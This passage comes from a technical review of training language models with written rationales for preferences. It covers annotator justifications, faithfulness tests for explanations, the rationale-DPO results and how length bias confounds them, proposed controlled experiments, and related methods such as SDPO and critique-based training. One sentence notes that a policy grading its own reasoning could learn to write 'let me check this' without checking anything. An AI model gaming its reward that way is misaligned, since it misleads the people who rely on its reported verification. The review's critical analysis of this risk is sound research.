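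The justifications average four sentences, and 98 per cent mention both responses. The annotators often disagreed, with a weighted Cohen's κ of only 0.49 before cleaning (1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance). Wang and colleagues kept the three most similar judgements for each pair and dropped pairs on which even those three differed widely, which raised κ to 0.84. When they needed one justification per pair, they picked at random from annotators whose verdict matched the overall one. A developer with several labelers should do the same, because otherwise a record may combine the majority's label with a dissenter's reason.

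The team also used a language model to count which qualities the justifications discuss.

| Quality | Share of justifications |
|---|---|
| Helpfulness | 77.5% |
| Correctness | 61.4% |
| Coherence | 30.3% |
| Verbosity | 23.6% |
| Complexity | 8.0% |
| Style, such as friendliness or humour | 5.9% |
| Agreement with the user's views or manner | 1.4% |

Wang and colleagues take the last two figures as a sign that their guidelines kept annotators focused on substance, but the annotators could equally have learned which reasons to give. Few people would write that they preferred an answer because it flattered them, and many wouldn't realize that was the reason. Human rationales are self-reports and can miss the real reason for a choice, though they are better evidence of it than a model's guess.

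Human reasons don't necessarily make better training data either. The team trained a 70-billion-parameter model to judge pairs of responses. It scored 88.1 on the RewardBench test set when it learned to write the justification before the verdict, and 90.0 when it learned the verdict alone.

*HelpSteer3-Preference* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) is a later collection, more than four times as large. Over 6,400 annotators from 77 countries and regions judged its 40,476 pairs, about half of them on science, code or languages other than English. Annotators needed a relevant degree to judge science questions and work experience as software engineers to judge code. Each explained their choice in one or two sentences of 10 to 50 words. They could search the internet but not use language models, an important rule for anyone who pays for human-written reasons. The licence permits commercial use,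 so a developer can try human-written rationales without collecting any.

Unfiltered reasons from the public are much lower in quality. The Kuaishou project asked viewers of live streams what they liked or disliked, and collected 1.92 million replies between February and August 2026. A language-model judge scored each reply for coherence, relevance, specificity, safety, agreement with the stated like or dislike, and grounding in the stream. A serious fault in relevance, safety, agreement or grounding disqualified a reply regardless of its other scores. Only 187,532 replies, or 9.8 per cent, passed.

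Only 6.8 per cent of the praise passed, compared with 24.2 per cent of the complaints, because much of the praise was generic. Live streams differ greatly from pairs of written answers, but the result suggests that asking what is wrong with the rejected answer will produce more specific rationales than asking for praise of the chosen one.

### Checking an explanation by changing the answer

If an answer won because of some feature, removing that feature should make the answer less attractive. *RewardExplainer* (He, Wu and colleagues, 2026) uses this idea to test explanations of a reward model's scores.

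The method starts with two answers to the same prompt, one of which the reward model scores higher. An explainer model lists specific behaviours that might account for the difference. For each behaviour, a language model rewrites both answers, adding the behaviour to the lower-scoring one and removing it from the higher-scoring one, while changing as little else as possible. An explanation passes if adding the behaviour raises the score and removing it lowers the score.

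He and colleagues then use the results as training data. They first fine-tune the explainer on GPT-4o's explanations, then sample many candidates for each pair. The explanations that pass become the chosen text in DPO pairs, and an equal number that fail become the rejected text. The table gives the percentage of explanations that passed both tests for three reward models. The team tried three small explainers, and the one in the table has 4 billion parameters.

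| Explainer | FsfairX-LLaMA3 | Skywork-Reward-V2 | RM-Mistral-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 35.6 | 35.0 | 38.1 |
| Qwen3-4B after fine-tuning | 32.3 | 27.1 | 38.0 |
| Qwen3-4B after DPO | 48.4 | 41.4 | 42.9 |

DPO improved the explainer in every case, and the small model overtook its much larger teacher. Almost two thirds of GPT-4o's explanations failed, which is a concern for anyone who generates rationales with a prompt. Some of those failures may come from the rewriting, since it is hard to change only one feature of a text, and GPT-4o is now an old model. Still, a fluent explanation from a capable model does not guarantee that the feature it names had any effect.

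The test measures faithfulness to a reward model rather than to people, so it suits datasets labeled by a reward model, where the developer can rewrite the answers and score them again. With human labels, the developer would need either a reward model that predicts those labels well or new judgments of the rewritten answers from the labelers, which are affordable for a sample. In the Canberra pair, the developer could delete the claim about Sydney from the long answer and ask the labelers again. If nearly everyone still prefers the short answer as strongly as before, the false claim was not the main reason for their preference.

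### A filter that hides the label

A test that needs fewer resources can cover the whole dataset. It removes any statement of which response won from each rationale, then checks whether what remains contains a reason that helps a reader identify the winner.

The developer first masks every phrase that reveals the winner, such as "Response 1 is better", "the preferred answer" or "the response above". Replacing these phrases with "one answer" and "the other" is better than deleting whole sentences. In the HelpSteer2 data, nearly half of the sentences that name the winner also contain the word "because", so deleting them would often remove the reason too.

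A judge model, preferably not the one that wrote the rationales, then sees the prompt and the two answers in random order, without the label. It estimates the probability that each answer won, first without the masked rationale and then with it. The gain in bits is

log₂( probability of the recorded winner with the rationale / probability without it )

Averaged over many pairs, this roughly estimates the mutual information in the formula above, with the judge's probabilities in place of the true ones. The first run is essential because a good judge can often pick the winner from the answers alone, and a correct verdict would then not be evidence that the rationale is informative.

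Here are some invented results for the Canberra pair. In the last row, the dataset wrongly records the long answer as the winner.

| Masked rationale | Without it | With it | Gain (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|
| "One answer falsely claims that Sydney was once the capital." | 0.60 | 0.95 | +0.66 |
| "One answer is more helpful and better written." | 0.60 | 0.62 | +0.05 |
| "One answer is better because it mentions several cities." | 0.60 | 0.15 | −2.00 |
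| "One answer is better because it adds historical context." (wrong label) | 0.40 | 0.80 | +1.00 |

The first rationale is worth keeping. The second should be discarded because it is a stock phrase that would fit almost any pair. The third should also be discarded because it describes the rejected answer, as one of the two kidney rationales must have done.

The fourth rationale passes with the highest score, although it defends a wrong label. The filter's main limit is that a writer who knows the label can usually find a persuasive argument for it. The preceding column shows that the judge favored the other label before reading the rationale. A large gain that reverses the judge's preference is therefore a reason to inspect the pair.

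Another check is to have the same writer explain the opposite label. If the judge finds both rationales equally convincing, neither adds much evidence beyond the label that prompted it. Deciding whether the label is right then requires a fresh human judgement or a factual check.

Some pairs are so easy that the judge gives the winner a probability of 0.98 without a rationale. A rationale can then add at most 0.03 bits, so a fixed threshold above that would discard every rationale, however good. For easy pairs, it makes more sense to discard a rationale only if it lowers the winner's probability.

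The developer should also run the filter on shuffled rationales. Their average gain should be zero or negative. If it is clearly positive, the masked texts still reveal which response won, perhaps through a leftover "first" or "second".

This filter is easier to pass than the rewriting tests. After DPO, the Qwen3-4B explainer of He and colleagues predicted preferences with 91.6 per cent accuracy on the first reward model, but only 48.4 per cent of its explanations passed both rewriting tests. An explanation can identify the winner by a feature that did not affect the score. It is sensible to run the label test on every rationale, rewrite the answers for a few hundred of those that pass, and use the results to decide whether to change the writer or its instruction before training starts.

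## Testing whether rationales improved the model

Nearly all the evidence for rationale-DPO comes from the paper that introduced it. Just et al. found that it beat DPO with fewer preference pairs, but their models also wrote much shorter answers, and the judge was told to favour concise ones. Anyone considering the method needs to know how much of the gain remains after accounting for length and chance.

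### The main results

The team trained four models with 7 or 8 billion parameters: Mistral-7B-v0.1, Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.2, Zephyr-7B-Beta and Llama-3-8B-Instruct. Most of the results are for Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.2 trained with rationales it generated. Orca and UltraFeedback each supplied up to 12,000 training pairs and 512 test prompts. Both methods started from a model fine-tuned for one epoch on the chosen answers, then ran for one epoch, with γ = 2 for the rationale term. To compare the answers, the team queried GPT-4o three times, shuffled the order of the two answers and averaged the win rates.

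On Orca, DPO's win rate against the fine-tuned model rose with the number of pairs and levelled off near 60 per cent at 9,000. Rationale-DPO reached that rate with 3,000 pairs and later passed 66 per cent. The rationale term roughly doubles the computation per pair, so training on 3,000 pairs with rationales takes about as much computation as training on 6,000 without. Compared with DPO on 9,000 pairs, that is a third less computation and two thirds fewer labels.

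The team also compared rationale-DPO directly with a DPO model trained on 11,000 Orca pairs or 12,000 UltraFeedback pairs. Rationale-DPO won more often than it lost when trained on as few as 1,000 pairs, and with more data it won over 60 per cent of comparisons on both datasets. On UltraFeedback, however, the DPO model was probably not the strongest version, because DPO's win rate against the fine-tuned model fell as the number of training pairs grew, and the team chose the version trained on all 12,000.

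With ORPO on Orca, the version with rationales won 55 per cent of comparisons and plain ORPO won 43.

Just and colleagues also tested for hallucination with TriviaQA, a set of factual questions. Accuracy was 34.9 per cent after DPO on Orca and 35.7 after rationale-DPO. With UltraFeedback as the training data, the figures were 31.5 and 33.1. They interpret this as a loss of truthfulness under DPO, but they give no score for the fine-tuned model that both methods started from, so both may have lowered accuracy. The test also counts only exact matches, which favours a model that replies with only a name over one that puts the same name in a sentence.

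Rationales don't stop a model from inventing facts, as one of the paper's printed samples illustrates. The prompt asks for an article about two cricketers, Jack Tector and Nathan Smith, who have received their first call-ups for Ireland. DPO's article makes Tector 23 and Smith 21, and rationale-DPO's reverses their ages. Smith is a left-arm spinner in one article and an opening batsman in the other.

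Longer training did not help. After one, two and three epochs, the win rate against DPO was 76, 75 and 74 per cent with general rationales, and 74, 71 and 74 per cent with detailed ones. These figures are hard to reconcile with the rest of the paper. All the other runs lasted one epoch, yet no win rate in the test of different γ values exceeds 66 per cent. The paper doesn't name the model that produced the higher figures, so they are useful only for comparing the epochs.

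### Shorter answers and a judge that likes them

The table gives average lengths. The figures for the datasets are in characters, and those for the models' answers appear to be too.

| Dataset | Chosen answers | Rejected answers | DPO's answers | Rationale-DPO's answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Orca | 784 | 978 | 2,021 | 364 |
| UltraFeedback | 1,305 | 1,124 | 2,066 | 1,299 |

On Orca, rationale-DPO's answers were less than a fifth as long as DPO's. The judge was told to choose the response that was "more helpful, harmless, and concise", so brevity counted in rationale-DPO's favour. The rationales also encourage brevity. All three general rationales printed in the paper fault the rejected answer for including too much, and Just and colleagues note that answers became much shorter when the rationales mentioned conciseness.

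A mild preference for short answers would be enough to explain the main result. If the two models' answers were equally good and GPT-4o picked the shorter one 60 per cent of the time, rationale-DPO would win about 60 per cent of comparisons. In Rafailov and colleagues' summarisation experiment, asking GPT-4 to consider conciseness moved its verdicts by seven points.

The DPO baseline on Orca also looks odd, because its answers were more than two and a half times as long as the chosen ones. The paper attributes long answers to the data, since the chosen answers in UltraFeedback are longer than the rejected ones, but in Orca they are shorter. One sample question is where a narrator who plans a semester in Finland is likely to be in a few months. DPO's answer gives the conclusion three times and still hasn't finished where the printed text breaks off. The model may not have learned when to stop,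 in which case training on thousands of short rationales could have fixed the problem whatever reasons they contained.

Some of the shortening was an improvement. In another sample, the prompt asks for a tweet expressing a single sentiment. DPO wrote tweets for all the sentiments, while rationale-DPO wrote only the one requested. A user would prefer the rationale-DPO answer, which is also shorter, because it follows the instruction. Since an answer can be both shorter and better, a test has to separate brevity from quality without treating every short answer as suspect.

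An inexpensive first step would be to judge the same answers again without the word "concise".

### How far AlpacaEval 2.0 answers the length objection

The best evidence that length isn't the whole explanation comes from AlpacaEval 2.0. Just and colleagues trained Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.2 and Llama-3-8B-Instruct on Orca and had GPT-4 Turbo judge the results. For both models, rationale-DPO had higher raw and length-controlled win rates than DPO.

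The appendix of *SP^2DPO* (2026) describes how length control works. The benchmark fits a logistic regression to the judge's verdicts that separates the effect of quality from the effect of length, then sets the difference in length to zero. In simplified form,

P(first answer wins) = σ(q + b × d)

where q is the difference in quality, d is the difference in length and b is the judge's taste for length. Suppose q is 0.1 and b × d is 0.3. The raw win rate is then σ(0.4), or 60 per cent, and the length-controlled one is σ(0.1), or 52.5.

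DPO and rationale-DPO gave answers of almost equal length, so there was little to correct for. The original models' answers averaged 1,899 and 1,676 characters, DPO's 1,759 and 1,632, and rationale-DPO's 1,750 and 1,627. (The first figure in each pair is probably for Llama, since *SimPO* (2024) also gives 1,899 for the untrained Llama model.) A difference of five or nine characters can't explain a higher win rate.

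So rationales probably did more than shorten the answers, but how much more is uncertain because each result comes from a single run. *AlphaPO* (2025) reports standard errors of 1.25 to 1.47 points for similar models on AlpacaEval 2, so a gap between two models should exceed about four points before anyone relies on it. The raw and length-controlled win rates also come from the same verdicts, so the four results in favour of rationales count as only two independent ones.

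The AlpacaEval result doesn't necessarily apply to the main experiments either, where the length gap was very large and length control would work poorly. If one model's answers are shorter by about the same amount on every prompt, d hardly varies and the regression cannot separate q from b × d. The correction is imperfect even with ordinary gaps. In *Following Length Constraints in Instructions* (2024), one model's length-controlled win rate ranged from 23 to 29 per cent depending only on how long an answer it was instructed to write.

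It is still unclear why training on the same dataset produced a fivefold difference in response length on Orca's test prompts and none on AlpacaEval. Many Orca prompts are closed tasks, such as extracting facts from a sentence, which need only a short answer. Rationale-DPO may have learned to adapt its length to the task. In the cricket sample, its article is about as long as DPO's, which fits this explanation.

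### Which gaps are larger than chance

With 512 prompts, a win rate of 57 per cent has a standard error of

√(0.57 × 0.43 / 512) = 0.022

or 2.2 points. A 95 per cent interval runs from about 53 to 61, so the result is unlikely to come from two equally good models. Querying the judge three times makes each verdict more reliable but doesn't add any prompts.

When two models are each compared with a third, the errors in both win rates contribute to the error in their difference. If the two models have win rates of 66 and 60 per cent against the fine-tuned model, the standard error of the 6-point difference is √(2.1² + 2.2²) = 3.0 points. It may be somewhat smaller because both models answered the same prompts.

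| Reported result | Gap (points) | Standard error | Gap in standard errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rationale-DPO against DPO, 60% | 10 from an even result | 2.2 | 4.6 |
| Rationale-DPO against DPO, 57% | 7 from an even result | 2.2 | 3.2 |
| ORPO with rationales, 55% to 43% (half of the ties to each side) | 6 from an even result | 2.2 | 2.8 |
| 66% against 60%, both versus the fine-tuned model | 6 | 3.0 | 2.0 |
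| Second epoch, detailed rationales, 74% to 71% | 3 | 2.8 | 1.1 |
| Zephyr with detailed rationales, 51% | 1 from an even result | 2.2 | 0.5 |

Whether the TriviaQA differences are distinguishable from chance depends on the number of questions, which the paper doesn't give. The standard validation set has about 18,000. If the paper used all of them, the difference is 3.3 standard errors on UltraFeedback but only 1.6 on Orca. With 1,000 questions, neither difference would be distinguishable from chance.

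These standard errors account only for the choice of test prompts. Retraining the model with another random seed would also change the result, but the paper doesn't report repeated runs. Since γ made no visible difference, the spread of win rates across its six values gives a rough estimate of the variation between runs. Within each combination of model and rationale type, the standard deviation was about 1.8 points. If the DPO opponent varies just as much from run to run, the standard error of a direct comparison grows from 2.2 to 3.4 points. The 60 per cent results would then still be clear and the 57 per cent result would be borderline, but the gain for ORPO could easily be due to chance.

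### Replications

A limited search of papers from 2025 and 2026 found no independent replication of rationale-DPO and no other study that trains a policy by adding a rationale loss to a preference loss. The closest is *MM-RLHF*, which uses a critique loss to train a reward model rather than a policy.

Several projects instead include the explanation in the texts that DPO compares. In *POVQA* (2025), each text in a pair consists of a rationale and an answer to a question about a video. The paper treats DPO as optional and cautions that small preference sets can make training unstable. *Teaching Large Language Models Number-Focused Headline Generation With Key Element Rationales* (2025) trains Mistral-7B-v0.3 and Llama-3.1-8B on pairs of better and worse rationales for news headlines, and He and colleagues do the same with explanations of a reward model's scores. None of these experiments shows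 whether an added rationale term improves ordinary answers.

The published results therefore cover only models from 2023 and 2024, with at most 8 billion parameters and 12,000 training pairs. Rationales might help newer models more, because a stronger model would write more accurate ones, or less, because it may not need them as much.

### Comparisons missing from the paper

Adding a rationale term changes four things at once: the policy trains on more text, some of that training is supervised, the policy's answers get shorter, and its training data includes reasons for the preferences. The paper compares rationale-DPO mainly with plain DPO, so any of these changes could account for the gain.

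An extra loss term can help even if it contains no rationales. *We Can't Understand AI Using our Existing Vocabulary* (2025) reports that early DPO runs suffered from likelihood displacement and the sampled text degenerated. Switching to a variant that also rewards raising the preferred output's probability above its initial value made training much more stable. An NLL term on the chosen answers is a similar remedy, so DPO with that term is a useful baseline for testing rationales. Pan and colleagues' results also support including it, because they found that the quality of the chosen answers matters most to DPO's performance.

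Shorter answers can also raise win rates when a model is trained without rationales. *Length Desensitization in Direct Preference Optimization* compared plain DPO with R-DPO, which adds Park and colleagues' length penalty, and with its own method, LD-DPO. The table gives length-controlled win rates on AlpacaEval 2, with the average number of tokens per answer in brackets.

| Starting model | DPO | R-DPO | LD-DPO |
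|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 13B, base | 6.7% (266) | 7.6% (198) | 10.4% (208) |
| Llama 2 13B, chat | 25.5% (487) | 26.3% (461) | 28.2% (449) |
| Llama 3 8B, base | 12.6% (235) | 12.2% (155) | 16.8% (144) |
| Llama 3 8B, instruct | 40.2% (393) | 41.1% (318) | 44.0% (308) |
| Qwen2 7B, base | 10.2% (204) | 8.8% (168) | 12.1% (155) |
| Qwen2 7B, instruct | 35.6% (437) | 38.9% (365) | 40.9% (356) |

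LD-DPO gained two to five points over DPO in all six settings. R-DPO also shortened the answers but did worse than DPO in two of the settings. In *AlphaDPO* (2024), R-DPO barely improved on DPO, scoring 40.3 against 40.2 per cent on Llama 3 and 21.4 against 20.3 on Mistral. LD-DPO is therefore the harder baseline to beat, and a rationale method that only matched it would be an inefficient way to shorten answers.

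Short answers are not the goal for every task, though. In *Exploring the Potential of Offline RL for Reasoning in LLMs* (2025), DPO lengthened the outputs of a 32-billion-parameter reasoning model by 25 per cent, and LD-DPO lengthened them by 19 per cent. The paper reports that LD-DPO raised the model's Arena-Hard score from 78.9 to 89.0 per cent. A term that taught such a model to be brief could remove useful steps.

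The DPO baseline may also have been poorly tuned. Just and colleagues took its settings from the HALOs library and reported a range of values only for γ.

### A fair test

A fair test trains the same starting model in several ways and changes one thing at a time.

| Training | What it controls for |
|---|---|
| Plain DPO | The baseline |
| DPO with NLL on the chosen answers | An added supervised loss |
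| Length-penalised DPO, preferably LD-DPO | Shorter answers |
| DPO with shuffled rationales | Extra training on the same prose |
| DPO with neutral descriptions | Practice in reading and describing both answers |
| DPO with real rationales | – |

Shuffled rationales are too easy to beat because they can teach the policy to ignore its prompt, so the test also includes neutral descriptions, which describe a pair of answers without saying which is better. Each should be about as long as the real rationale. For the Canberra pair, it could be "One answer names Canberra in a single sentence. The other names it after a passage about Sydney and Melbourne."

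**Data and settings.** Each version needs its own search over β and the learning rate, with the same number of trials. The developer should then compare the versions on equal numbers of pairs and again on equal numbers of training tokens. With the example lengths used earlier, 12,000 plain pairs contain as many tokens as about 5,900 pairs with rationales. The comparison on equal pairs is the right one when labels are scarce, and the one on equal tokens is right when computing power is limited.

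**Seeds and prompts.** Five seeds per version and 2,000 test prompts would be a reasonable size. The prompts would then contribute a standard error of about 1.1 points, and run-to-run variation another 1.1 if the estimate of 1.8 points per run is right. The combined standard error would be 1.6 points, small enough to detect a true win rate of 55 per cent nearly nine times out of ten. Just and colleagues needed two to three GPU-hours on Nvidia A100s for a run on 12,000 pairs, so the thirty final runs would take a manageable 60 to 90 GPU-hours, plus the search for settings.

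The test should use two judge models from different developers, neither of which wrote the rationales. A policy trained on a model's rationales may pick up that model's preferences, which would bias the model toward the policy's answers if it were the judge. The judges' instructions should not mention conciseness. Each judge should compare every pair of answers in both orders, and a verdict that changes with the order should count as a tie. It is also worth asking people to judge the answers to a few hundred of the prompts on which the two judge models disagree.

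The developer should report the average answer length for each version next to its raw and length-controlled win rates. If the lengths differ greatly, the developer can check the result directly by comparing the versions only on prompts where their answers are within, say, 10 per cent of each other in length. This leaves fewer prompts, and they may not be typical, but the check doesn't depend on a regression.

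### Reversing the misleading cue

Win rates can show that a policy improved, but not whether rationales helped it learn why answers won. The argument for rationales was that they identify the reason for a preference, which a preference pair alone does not. Testing this requires training pairs in which a misleading cue is correlated with quality and test pairs in which that correlation is reversed.

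Length is a convenient cue. In 90 per cent of the training pairs, the chosen answer is accurate and short and the rejected one is long and contains an error. In the other 10 per cent, the accurate answer is the longer one. The reversed test set contains only pairs of the second kind, such as an accurate paragraph on the phases of the Moon and a short sentence that gets the cause wrong. The two answers in each pair should differ only in length and accuracy, which takes some care. In *Mitigating Length Bias in RLHF Through a Causal Lens*, Kim, Oh and Lee also generate pairs, but to separate the quality of an answer's content from its verbosity when training reward models.

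The table shows how two imaginary policies would rank the answers in new pairs.

| What the policy learned | Correct on pairs like the training data | Correct on reversed pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Shorter is better | 90% | 0% |
| Accurate is better, with some mistakes | 85% | 85% |

An ordinary held-out set would favour the wrong policy.

A good score on the reversed test is more convincing if short answers won during training, because terseness then lowers the score. If long answers won, a rationale model that had merely become terse would seem not to rely on the length cue.

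The developer can also use the same pairs to test whether the policy responds to the content of the rationales. The developer writes two sets of rationales, one that points out the factual error and one that praises brevity, and trains a policy on each. If the content matters, the first set should raise accuracy on reversed pairs above plain DPO's and the second should lower it. If both sets have the same effect, the policy is responding to the extra training, not the content of the rationales.

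Besides measuring ranking accuracy, the developer should sample answers to questions that need a fairly long reply and count the factual errors, because the margin and the generated answers can change independently.

### What each outcome would mean

It is best to decide before training how large a gain would justify the effort of adding rationales, because with this many comparisons, at least one will almost certainly favour them.

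| Outcome | Most likely meaning |
|---|---|
| Real rationales beat plain DPO overall, but not among answers of similar length | The gain comes from brevity, and a length-penalised loss is cheaper |
| They do no better than NLL on the chosen answers | Any added supervised term would have helped |
| They do no better than neutral descriptions | Reading and describing the pairs helps, but the reasons add nothing |
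| They do no better than shuffled rationales | The rationales are too poor to use, or the rationale loss hardly affects the answers |
| They beat every control but not on reversed pairs | Rationales improve the answers, perhaps by teaching facts or style, but don't correct the misleading cue |
| They beat every control and also do better on reversed pairs | The policy has learned what decided the preferences, as the original argument claims |
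| They win with equal pairs but not with equal tokens | Rationales are worthwhile only when labels are scarce |
| One judge prefers them and the other doesn't | The gain may reflect one judge's taste, and people should decide |

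## Other ways to train with rationales

The rationale term teaches the policy to write explanations, and any effect on its ordinary answers is indirect. Other methods tie rationales more closely to the answers by putting them inside the answers, showing them to the model as temporary context during training, or using them to train a reward model.

### Reasoning inside the answer

A model can write out its reasoning before giving its final answer to a problem, and ordinary DPO can then train on pairs of these complete outputs. In this kind of work, "rationale" means the reasoning that leads to an answer, not an explanation of why one output was preferred over another. Here is an invented training record.

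| Field | Text |
|---|---|
| Question | Which city is the capital of Australia: Sydney, Canberra or Melbourne? |
| Chosen output | Parliament moved from Melbourne to Canberra in 1927, and Sydney is only a state capital. Answer: Canberra. |
| Rejected output | The capital is usually the largest city. Answer: Sydney. |

The DPO loss stays the same, and y contains both the reasoning and the answer. A program can label the outputs by checking the final answer, but a correct answer doesn't prove that the reasoning was sound. For example, a model asked for the capital of Australia could reason that "Sydney seems too obvious", answer Canberra, and pass the check.

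*Self-Training Meets Consistency* (Lee, Sakaguchi and Bak, 2024) introduced CREST, a method meant to catch such cases. The model writes 16 rationales for each multiple-choice question and derives an answer from each. It then uses each rationale to answer a follow-up question about every option, such as "Is Melbourne correct?" The remark about Sydney doesn't help the model judge Melbourne, so it should score lower than the rationale in the table.

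CREST first fine-tunes the model on reasoning that led to the right answer and to few wrong answers on the follow-up questions. It then applies DPO to a mixture of pairs, some ranked by results on the original question and others by results on the follow-ups. The table shows percentage accuracy on multiple-choice tests of logical reasoning (ReClor), school science (ARC-Challenge) and common sense (CSQA).

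| Model and training | ReClor | ARC-Challenge | CSQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B, fine-tuned on filtered reasoning | 66.1 | 81.4 | 79.4 |
| Llama 3 8B, the same followed by DPO | 69.5 | 81.9 | 81.4 |
| Llama 3 8B, fine-tuned on correct answers only | 77.4 | 80.8 | 80.2 |
| Gemma 7B, fine-tuned on filtered reasoning | 67.9 | 84.2 | 80.5 |
| Gemma 7B, the same followed by DPO | 70.0 | 84.5 | 80.7 |
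| Gemma 7B, fine-tuned on correct answers only | 81.9 | 85.6 | 84.4 |

DPO improved all six scores, though some of the gains are tiny. Llama's half-point gain on ARC-Challenge is about six questions. Fine-tuning on the correct answers without reasoning did better than CREST in four of the six comparisons, and by a wide margin on ReClor. Some of ReClor's test questions have known biases, which a model might exploit without following the logic. Still, a developer who needs only the right option should try fine-tuning on the answers first.

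Reasoning is easier to justify in mathematics, where a model can seldom guess the result. *Iterative Reasoning Preference Optimization* (Pang, Yuan and colleagues, 2024) sampled solutions, paired correct ones with incorrect ones, trained on the pairs, and repeated the process with the new model. Llama-2-70B-Chat's accuracy on GSM8K rose from 55.6 to 81.6 per cent. The paper added an NLL term on the chosen output to the DPO loss and found it crucial. Likelihood displacement is a plausible explanation for why the term was needed, because two solutions to the same problem often share most of their text.

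Zhang, Yao and colleagues (2025) used a similar loop after DeepSeek-R1 drew attention to training on checkable answers. They started from the base version of Qwen2.5-Math-7B and built their preference data with rule-based rewards.

The chosen reasoning should preferably come from the model itself. *ExPO* (2025) finds that DPO can reach a misleadingly low loss when the model would not have produced the chosen reasoning, and instead has the model write its own explanation. Differences in style are a likely cause. If every chosen solution comes from a textbook and every rejected one from the model, the policy can tell them apart by their wording and learn little mathematics.

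*Reasoning-Guided Exploration for Online DPO* (Hu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) extends this approach to prompts without a checkable answer. The policy being trained grades the reasoning in each sampled response for coherence, depth and signs of verification, while a separate reward model grades the response for qualities such as helpfulness. A weighted ranking combines the grades, so that better reasoning decides between responses of similar quality. The paper reports substantial gains in instruction following and competitive results on academic tests. However, because the policy grades its own reasoning and the rubric rewards signs of verification, the policy could learn to write "let me check this" without checking anything.

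At deployment, a model trained this way has to write its reasoning before every answer. With 200 tokens of reasoning and a 10-token answer, it generates 21 times as much text as a model that answers directly. The extra text is worthwhile if the task needs intermediate steps or the user wants to read them, but it is wasted on a question such as what the capital of Australia is.

DPO on such outputs also does not identify which step of the reasoning was wrong. If a rejected solution has nine correct steps and one mistake, DPO pushes down its probability wherever the text differs from the chosen solution, even in the correct steps.

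### Feedback as temporary context

Programs that fail usually produce an error message, which is much more informative than a label of "wrong". A model given the message can often work out what it should have written instead. *Reinforcement Learning via Self-Distillation* (Hübotter, Lübeck et al., 2026) introduces Self-Distillation Policy Optimization (SDPO), which uses this ability to find the faulty tokens. Despite its name, SDPO isn't a variant of DPO and needs no preference pairs.

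A training record has a question x, an attempt y that the current model has just written, and feedback f. The procedure has five steps.

1. The model writes several attempts at the question.
2. The environment checks them and returns feedback, such as an error message or a failed test.
3. The software builds a second prompt from the question and the feedback. If another attempt at the same question succeeded, the prompt can include it as a sample solution.
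4. The model reads this prompt and recomputes the probability of every next token in its original attempt. It doesn't write a new one.
5. A training step moves the model's predictions without the feedback towards its predictions with the feedback.

The loss is

Σ_t KL( π(· | x, y_<t) ‖ π(· | x, f, y_<t) )

where y_<t is the attempt up to token t. The software treats the second distribution, the "self-teacher", as fixed during the step. Otherwise the loss could also fall because the model learned to ignore the feedback.

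In an example from the paper, the task is to write a Python function that returns all numbers from 1 to n. The model writes `range(1, n + 1)`, and the feedback is "Don't include n." The predictions after `range(1, n` might look like this (the probabilities are invented).

| Next token | Without feedback | With feedback | Log of the ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| `+` | 0.90 | 0.20 | −1.50 |
| `)` | 0.10 | 0.80 | +2.08 |

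The divergence at this point is 0.9 × 1.50 − 0.1 × 2.08 = 1.15, and training makes the closing bracket more likely. At other tokens the two sets of predictions nearly agree, so training hardly changes them. GRPO instead gives every token in an attempt the same weight. If one attempt in four succeeds, each token in a failed attempt, including the correct ones, gets a weight of 0 − 0.25 = −0.25. If every attempt fails, all the weights are zero and the model learns nothing.

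The main experiment trained Qwen3-8B on 131 programming problems from LiveCodeBench. The model solved 27.9 per cent before training, 41.2 per cent after GRPO and 48.8 per cent after SDPO. SDPO matched GRPO's final score with a quarter as many attempts. Training and evaluation appear to have used the same problems, and half of the evaluation's unit tests were also used in training. The setup is the same for both methods, but it makes their scores a poor guide to performance on new problems. It also undermines the comparison with Claude Sonnet 4, which scored 40.5 per cent without this training.

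Hübotter and colleagues tested what helped by averaging SDPO's weights over each attempt, so that every token in an attempt again received the same weight. This version still beat GRPO but did worse than full SDPO, so both the content of the feedback and the token-level weights contribute. The kind of feedback also mattered. After 60 steps, the model reached 39.9 per cent with error messages and test results, 42.6 per cent with its own successful solutions, and 48.3 per cent with both.

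On science questions and tool use, where the only feedback was a successful attempt at the same question, SDPO averaged 70.2 per cent after training and GRPO averaged 66.6. SDPO's answers were less than a third as long as GRPO's. GRPO did better on biology with both models tested, and on tool use with one of them.

SDPO's most distinctive strength is that it can learn before it first solves a problem. On nine problems that Qwen3-8B almost never solved, training with SDPO on one problem at a time found a solution within 2,750 attempts in 53.2 per cent of runs, compared with 41.5 per cent for repeated sampling from the unchanged model.

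SDPO depends on the model's ability to use feedback, and it did worse than GRPO with Qwen2.5-1.5B. Misleading feedback would also produce misleading targets. The self-teacher has to change slowly. When it used the latest parameters without smoothing, training eventually diverged and the best accuracy was only 36.1 per cent.

### Learning from critiques

Error messages are available only for tasks that a program can check. *Expanding the Capabilities of Reinforcement Learning via Text Feedback* (Song, Chen and colleagues, 2026) used written critiques instead. A 235-billion-parameter model criticised Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct's first attempt at each task, and Llama then wrote a second. The aim was to improve the first attempt, because users rarely want to criticise an answer before they get a good one.

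The study compares two ways to use the critiques. The first, called self-distillation, trains the model to give the revised answer to the original prompt, without the critique. The weight of a revised answer is its reward minus the average reward of the first attempts. If two of eight first attempts succeeded, a correct revision has a weight of 1 − 0.25 = 0.75. Subtracting the average reward of the revised answers would be a mistake, because if all eight revisions were correct, every weight would be zero even though the model still fails most of the time without a critique.

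The second method, feedback modelling, adds a loss for predicting the critique:

λ × ( −log π(critique | question, attempt) )

This has the same form as the rationale term, but it is used alongside a reinforcement learning loss, and each critique is about a single attempt. The results below are for first attempts without feedback. The first five rows show percentage accuracy, and the last two show a judge's score out of 10.

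| Test | GRPO | GRPO with critiques and second attempts | Self-distillation | Feedback modelling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Knights and Knaves (logic puzzles) | 37.3 | 35.2 | 80.2 | 88.0 |
| Binary Matrix | 12.5 | 95.0 | 97.6 | 97.8 |
| Shortest Path | 38.5 | 38.4 | 83.0 | 90.5 |
| MATH500, trained on DAPO | 52.6 | 52.3 | 54.8 | 56.7 |
| MATH500, trained on DeepMath | 55.8 | 57.8 | 59.8 | 63.6 |
| LitBench (stories) | 6.83 | 6.41 | 8.80 | 8.40 |
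| WritingBench | 5.92 | 6.29 | 6.71 | 6.39 |

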